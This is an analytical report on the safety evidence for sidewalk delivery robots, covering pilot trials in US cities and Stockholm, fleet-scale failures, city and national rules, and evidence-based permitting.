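A robot's safety record can go out of date when its surroundings change, just as it can after a software update. Cities and companies usually test robots on routes that staff have checked, in decent weather and with someone close by to help. A wide rollout takes the same machines into unfamiliar streets, winter weather and lunchtime crowds, with fewer staff per robot. Even if each trip stayed equally safe, rare events would happen regularly because there would be many more trips.

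### What a clean pilot can't show

Suppose robots injure someone once every 500,000 trips. A pilot of 20,000 trips would average 0.04 injuries, so its chance of having none is e^(−0.04), or about 96%. Over 10 million trips, the number of deliveries Starship has completed, the same robots would injure about 20 people, most likely between 12 and 29.

A 20,000-trip pilot with no injuries is weak evidence that the robots injure someone only once every 500,000 trips. If they injured someone once every 20,000 trips, 25 times as often, the pilot would still have a 37% chance of no injuries. A pilot can also make safe robots look dangerous by chance. If 100 cities each ran this pilot with robots that had the lower injury rate, about four would have an injury. Those four would see a rate at least 25 times the true one and might ban robots that the other 96 approved.

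MyJoyOnline cites a forecast by the research firm Transforma Insight that 2.1 million delivery robots will be in operation by 2034. Starship's figures imply about two deliveries per robot per day. If the robots kept that pace and caused one injury per 500,000 trips, they would injure about 3,000 people a year. The forecast may be far too high, but a tenth as many robots would still injure about 300 people a year.

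The risk per trip is also likely to change. Suppose the rate is one injury per 2 million trips on quiet routes and one per 100,000 on crowded ones. A pilot of 20,000 quiet trips would have a 99% chance of no injuries. If half of the next 10 million trips were on crowded routes, the robots would injure about 53 people. Applying the quiet-route rate to all 10 million trips would give a prediction of five, even if that rate were known exactly.

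### The Knight Foundation trials

In 2021 the Knight Foundation, an American charity, paid for trials of Kiwibot's small robots in four US areas. Each area was to have up to ten robots and one human supervisor, according to Robotics and Automation News (2021). The table draws on Carey (2022, *Pilot results*) and Streetsblog USA.

| Area | Period in 2021 | Main difficulties | City official's verdict |
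|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | June to December | poor pavement, snow, low light, shops with paper records | better suited to denser places and campuses |
| San Jose | June to December | robots stuck or tipped over at obstructions | no obvious use that helped residents or businesses |
| Detroit | October to December | a wide road with a short walk signal | – |
| Miami-Dade | demonstrations in October and November | range of 1.6 to 2.4 km, too short for many restaurants | – |

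The Pittsburgh trial lasted six months, but under fairly easy conditions. According to Weinberg and colleagues, no more than three robots were ever active at once, and none went out in heavy rain or snow. At first an employee stayed near each robot, and later only a remote operator watched it. Residents placed only nine orders, so Kiwibot sent robots on 1,400 simulated deliveries with no cargo.

Simulated deliveries give robots useful practice among pedestrians. But a company can schedule them at any hour, whereas real orders come mostly at mealtimes, when restaurant streets are busiest. Real customers probably also order more when it rains. Because the trial had few real orders, it was a poor test of the times when a commercial fleet would make the most deliveries.

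Urbanism Next's *New Report Outlines Roadmap for Cities to Deploy Autonomous Delivery Technology* (2022), a University of Oregon research centre's press release on the results, describes more than 3,000 trips with no reported pedestrian safety incidents. But Weinberg and colleagues record that a robot in Pittsburgh collided with a seated café customer. The coordinators may not have counted someone in a chair as a pedestrian, or nobody may have told them about the collision. Even a perfect record over 3,000 trips could rule out only injury rates above about one per 1,000 trips.

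Nico Larco, who directs the centre, gave Streetsblog two reasons for the lack of conflicts. Each city had fewer than ten robots, and some of their usual routes had very few people on foot. He thought a much larger trial, or one in a denser area, might turn out differently.

But a robot has a range of about two kilometres, so the business needs many restaurants and customers close together. Pittsburgh's analyst thought the city wasn't dense enough. According to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, a company representative told the council of Glendale, California, that demand there was twice Miami's because there were many restaurants and distances were short. Successful companies will therefore tend to move into the crowded conditions that the Knight trials mostly avoided.

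### Stockholm's unaccompanied fleet

Since 2025, Starship has run a small fleet in a much harder setting, Stockholm's Södermalm. The district is dense, with narrow sidewalks, strollers, elderly residents and tourists, and its winters bring snow, ice and long hours of darkness. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark et al., 2026) describes the fleet as the first in Sweden to operate without attendants. Earlier Swedish trials of self-driving shuttle buses had required safety drivers.

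Researchers are following the robots for two years, filming them in different seasons and reviewing the clips with Starship, the city and the national transport agency. Filming can capture a parent who steers a stroller off the sidewalk but never complains. The researchers noticed early on that stalls selling Christmas trees affected the robots' routes. The stalls return every December, but a robot trained only on recordings from the rest of the year would have no examples of them.

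The project's first report, from March 2026, has no counts of incidents or interventions, so it's too early to tell from Stockholm whether the robots cope. Starship is a partner in the project and depends on permits from two of the other partners, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it shares. The small fleet will also limit how many rare encounters the cameras record.

### Chicago and Santa Monica

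Chicago's City Council approved the city's programme in 2022, and officials described it as a "small-scale pilot" on select sidewalks, according to Smart Cities Connect. Coco started in late 2024. Serve followed in September 2025 with a delivery area covering 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By spring 2026, the two companies had about 100 robots in the city.

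Chicago's transport department wants to know whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing people on the sidewalk, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. To find out, it would need to know how often the robots replaced a car trip and how often they delayed or displaced someone. Most of the public evidence so far is about residents' opinions of the robots.

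When Alderman Daniel La Spata asked 1st Ward residents about expanding the pilot program, nearly 84% of more than 750 respondents strongly opposed sharing sidewalks with the robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*. Respondents chose to take part, so the share of opponents in the whole ward could be much lower. Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward hosted some of Coco's first robots, told Axios he had received only a handful of questions.

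La Spata refused to let either company expand in his ward but left Coco's existing service in place, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. By June 2026, two small areas of the city were off limits to robots, according to MyJoyOnline. The programme kept growing elsewhere, and in early December Serve extended its service to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

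The programme ends after May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Expanding it in its last six months will produce evidence from new streets and another winter, but will also make the programme harder to end, because more restaurants and customers would lose a service they use.

Santa Monica's experience has been much calmer than Chicago's. Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's programme, says in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints about robots treating people brusquely are infrequent. Coco, the only operator, runs 50 to 100 robots there. Santa Monica has about 90,000 residents to Chicago's 2.7 million or so, which gives it at least 15 times as many robots per resident.

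This is good evidence that a large number of robots doesn't by itself lead to many complaints. But the difference between the cities has several possible explanations. Santa Monica has no snow and only one company, which is easier to supervise than two. Chicago also has an organised campaign that collects incidents through a web form. Without trip and incident counts from both cities, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the robots' behaviour.

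### Failures that need many robots

Some failures can't happen in a pilot with three robots. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking the sidewalk. Coco said in ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) that an error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. Residents responded to the video by complaining about robots obstructing sidewalks, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026).

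Each robot in such a cluster may be driving correctly. If a path is blocked, taking the next-best route is sensible for one robot, but ten robots with the same software and map will all choose the same route. Ten robots 0.9 metres long, with a metre between them, form an 18-metre line. One robot that meets a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk can back out, but a robot in the middle of the line has to wait for those behind it to move. A company can prevent this by staggering departures and limiting how many robots its routing software sends down one block.

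Robots can also block each other. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on the Knight trials, described to Next City a standoff between two delivery robots outside a Miami restaurant, which ended when one backed out. Two robots that each wait for the other to move will wait forever. Each robot could instead wait a random time before backing away. If each picks at random from five waiting times, they pick the same one 20% of the time, and do so three times in a row less than 1% of the time.

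Meetings between robots increase faster than the fleet grows. Three robots in one area form three pairs that could meet, whereas 100 robots form 4,950, so a fleet about 33 times as large has 1,650 times as many possible meetings. The increase is smaller if the company spreads its robots over a larger area, but most will still gather around the same restaurants.

Weather can disable many robots at once. Weinberg and colleagues cite four days of observations in Estonia when heavy snow left many robots stuck and passers-by freed some of them. Robots also got stuck in snow in Chicago. Suppose 2% of a 100-robot fleet needs rescuing on an ordinary day and 30% on a snowy one. At 30 minutes per rescue, the work rises from one hour to 15. Two workers would need seven and a half hours to recover all 30 robots, unless the company stopped taking orders when the snow began.

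A rule on how quickly a company must collect a broken-down robot would suit this problem. In Glendale, Councilmember Elen Asatryan pressed for shorter response times, according to Butcher. A company may easily meet a time limit with five robots on a dry day but be unable to meet it with 60 after a storm, so the city would have to test the limit under bad conditions.

### Rules in force

Cities and states differ on whether robots may use the sidewalk at all, and on what their operators owe the public.

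| Place | Access | Duties that bear on rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | state authorises companies; sidewalks, shoulders and bike lanes | yield to people and cyclists; report incidents within 24 hours |
| Los Angeles | city permit | insurance and indemnification |
| West Hollywood | city contract | penalties for violating disability-access rules or leaving the permitted area |
| Washington, D.C. | one operator | supply data on sidewalk obstructions |
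| Glendale | two operators with 30 robots each, for one year | city can cancel at 30 days' notice |
| San Francisco | less busy areas only | – |
| Toronto | no access to sidewalks or bike lanes | – |
| Sweden | national trial permit and city permit | demonstrate safety and risk management beforehand |
| Estonia | national traffic law covers robots | after an accident, stop safely and report any injury the operator can detect |

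None of the duties in the table sets a standard for a specific encounter, such as a wheelchair user at a curb ramp or a child running towards the robot. Sweden's comes closest, because the company has to make a safety case before it starts. Pennsylvania's reporting duty and Estonia's duties apply only after something has gone wrong, and the operator may not notice an injury, as in the Tallinn bus collision.

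Pennsylvania classes robots as pedestrians, which raises odd questions, such as whether a company could sue a property owner over an impassable sidewalk, as Weinberg and colleagues note. Sweden classes them as motorised equipment, so Stockholm could not use that category to keep them off very narrow streets without also banning motorbikes there, according to Pelikan and colleagues. A minimum-width rule for robots, one of the simplest protections for wheelchair users, would therefore need a new legal category in Sweden.

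According to the City of Pittsburgh's *Autonomous Technology*, the state decides which companies may operate in Pennsylvania. A city may therefore have little power to act when its own pilot shows that some sidewalks are unsuitable. Ardy Kassakhian told MyJoyOnline that robots appeared in Glendale without the city's permission and that councillors didn't at first know which company had supplied them. Urbanism Next favours city-level rules for now because they are easier to adjust as the technology changes. However, Pelikan and colleagues found that each municipality seems to develop its strategy almost from scratch, which wastes effort and makes results hard to compare.

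Data sharing is improving, but much of the data is about sidewalks rather than the robots' behaviour. Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, collected about 35,000 data points on sidewalk conditions in one year, according to Next City. More cities also require companies to use a common format, the Mobility Data Specification, to report where their robots operate. Cities could use such data to work out how far the robots travel, which they need to know to turn incident counts into rates.

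ISO 4448, a draft international standard for mobile robots in public areas, could eventually make rules more consistent. The Urban Robotics Foundation, a non-commercial group that takes part in the Stockholm project, is developing it. A common standard would be especially useful for robots' sounds and lights, because a blind pedestrian can't learn a different set of signals for each company. Pelikan and colleagues report that there is no clear standard for these signals yet. Even a finished ISO standard would bind companies only where a law, permit or contract requires it.

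Toronto's council took the strictest approach by banning sidewalk robots in December 2021, after its accessibility advisory committee raised safety concerns. A local company, Tiny Mile, had planned to have 200 robots by 2023, according to Policy Options. Ottawa imposed restrictions soon afterwards. A ban protects people from harm that a pilot might fail to detect, but the city gives up any benefit from the robots and has to rely on evidence from other places.

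### What each side argues

Operators defend the safety of their robots by citing long operating records, low speeds and fewer car trips. The records are substantial but provide little evidence about groups of people the robots rarely encounter. Low speed limits the harm from a collision. A Serve spokesperson told Axios that cars handle about 90% of last-mile deliveries and that robots make streets safer by replacing them. If about 90% of the trips robots replaced were car trips, the safety benefit could easily outweigh a few minor sidewalk injuries.

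The robots may not replace the same mix of trips. According to Futurism, another Serve representative, Yariel Diaz, said the robots suit deliveries within a mile and a half that aren't worth a human driver's time. Without the robots, some of those orders might have gone by bicycle, or the customer might have walked. Chicago could measure this by asking delivery platforms how couriers travelled on trips of that length before and after the robots arrived.

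Pedestrian and disability advocates object that the people who bear the risk often get nothing in return. Kyle Lucas of Better Streets Chicago told The Spokesman-Review that no sidewalk vehicles had smashed bus shelters before the robots came. The Chicago petition, which had about 4,400 signatures by June 2026, calls only for a pause until the city publishes safety and disability-access findings, holds a hearing and sets clear rules.

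The advocates' case becomes stronger as fleets grow, because an event that is rare per robot trip can become common for one person. Suppose robots wait at each curb ramp for 20 seconds and a wheelchair user crosses at ten corners on an outing. If two robots an hour pass each corner at random, the chance of finding at least one ramp occupied is about 11%. With 20 robots an hour, it is about 67%. A company's failure rate per robot trip would be the same in both cases, because the robots behave identically.

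Disabled people could also benefit from robots, although these benefits don't help someone whose way is blocked now. Residents at the Knight events suggested deliveries to people with disabilities as a promising use. Robots need many of the same ramps as wheelchairs, and in Venice, Los Angeles, Coco used its routing data to argue for three new curb ramps, which the city built. West Hollywood puts fees, fines and $4 per robot per day from advertising into a fund for accessibility improvements, and expects $40,000 to $80,000 a year.

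One operator has accepted the advocates' main principle. David Rodriguez, co-founder of Robot.com, told Next City that robots shouldn't use a sidewalk too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair user. He declined to give a minimum width, so cities and residents can't check whether the company follows this principle.

City officials disagree about the robots. San Jose's project lead saw little benefit to the community but remained open to more trials. In Glendale, Asatryan said she loved the robots and wanted more investment in safety. Kassakhian, by then mayor, voted against the one-year programme. He had earlier described a standoff between a robot and an elderly person on one of the city's narrow sidewalks.

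Researchers mostly want more evidence but differ on how to get it. MacGregor and Young argue in Policy Options for large observational studies and surveys before adoption widens, because small field studies can't capture exceptional situations. Larco wants more pilots, run jointly by cities and companies. Both approaches need many robots on real sidewalks to observe rare encounters, which raises the question of how to limit harm while the evidence accumulates.

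### Fixed routes, staged expansion and permits tied to evidence

Fixed routes are the easiest protection to set up. Staff can measure every sidewalk, check each ramp in person and exclude junctions with confusing signals. The robots also pass the same places repeatedly, so recurring problems show up quickly. But residents along those routes meet every robot in the fleet. A hundred robots on 10 kilometres of route average one every 100 metres, compared with one every two kilometres if they share 200 kilometres of streets. Fixed routes also don't prevent children or dogs from behaving unexpectedly, and success on them is weak evidence that the robots will succeed on other streets.

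Staged expansion addresses that weakness by adding new conditions gradually. The company learns most when it changes one thing at a time. If it starts winter service, enters a new district and cuts the number of operators in the same month, nobody can tell which change caused an increase in failures. The company can also introduce types of delivery in stages, and Urbanism Next's *Piloting Sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade county, Detroit, and San Jose* recommends starting with low-stakes ones. A late pizza is a nuisance, but Larco points out that an older person may have no other way to get medicine if the robot is stuck behind a parked car.

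A city can decide in advance what evidence it needs at each stage before letting the service grow. Suppose it allows 200,000 trips and permits further growth only if the robots injure fewer than three people. Robots that injure someone once every 500,000 trips would pass 99% of the time, while robots that do so once every 20,000 trips would pass only 0.3% of the time. If the city pauses the service at the third injury, the more dangerous robots would be paused after about 60,000 trips on average. They would have injured three people by then, compared with about 500 if the city had allowed 10 million trips from the start.

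The rule depends on injuries being reported. If only one injury in ten is reported to the city, the more dangerous robots would pass 92% of the time. Permits therefore need penalties for failing to report and a way for injured people to report directly.

Small cities also have too few trips to apply such a rule on their own. At two deliveries per robot per day, Glendale's 60 robots would make about 44,000 trips a year and need more than four years to reach 200,000. Five cities of that size could reach that number in about 11 months if they pooled their results, used the same definition of an injury, and kept the figures for each company and type of street separate.

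Existing permits contain parts of this approach. Glendale can stop its programme at 30 days' notice, so it can respond quickly to a serious problem, but that provision doesn't specify what result would justify expansion. Companies in Chicago must win a vote to continue past the programme's end date, but the date doesn't ensure that the council will have useful evidence by then. Urbanism Next assessed 220 pilots of new transport services, and its first recommendation was to define a pilot's goals. Chicago could still define its goals before May 2027 by publishing the injury rate, the level of obstruction and the number of car trips saved that would justify renewal.
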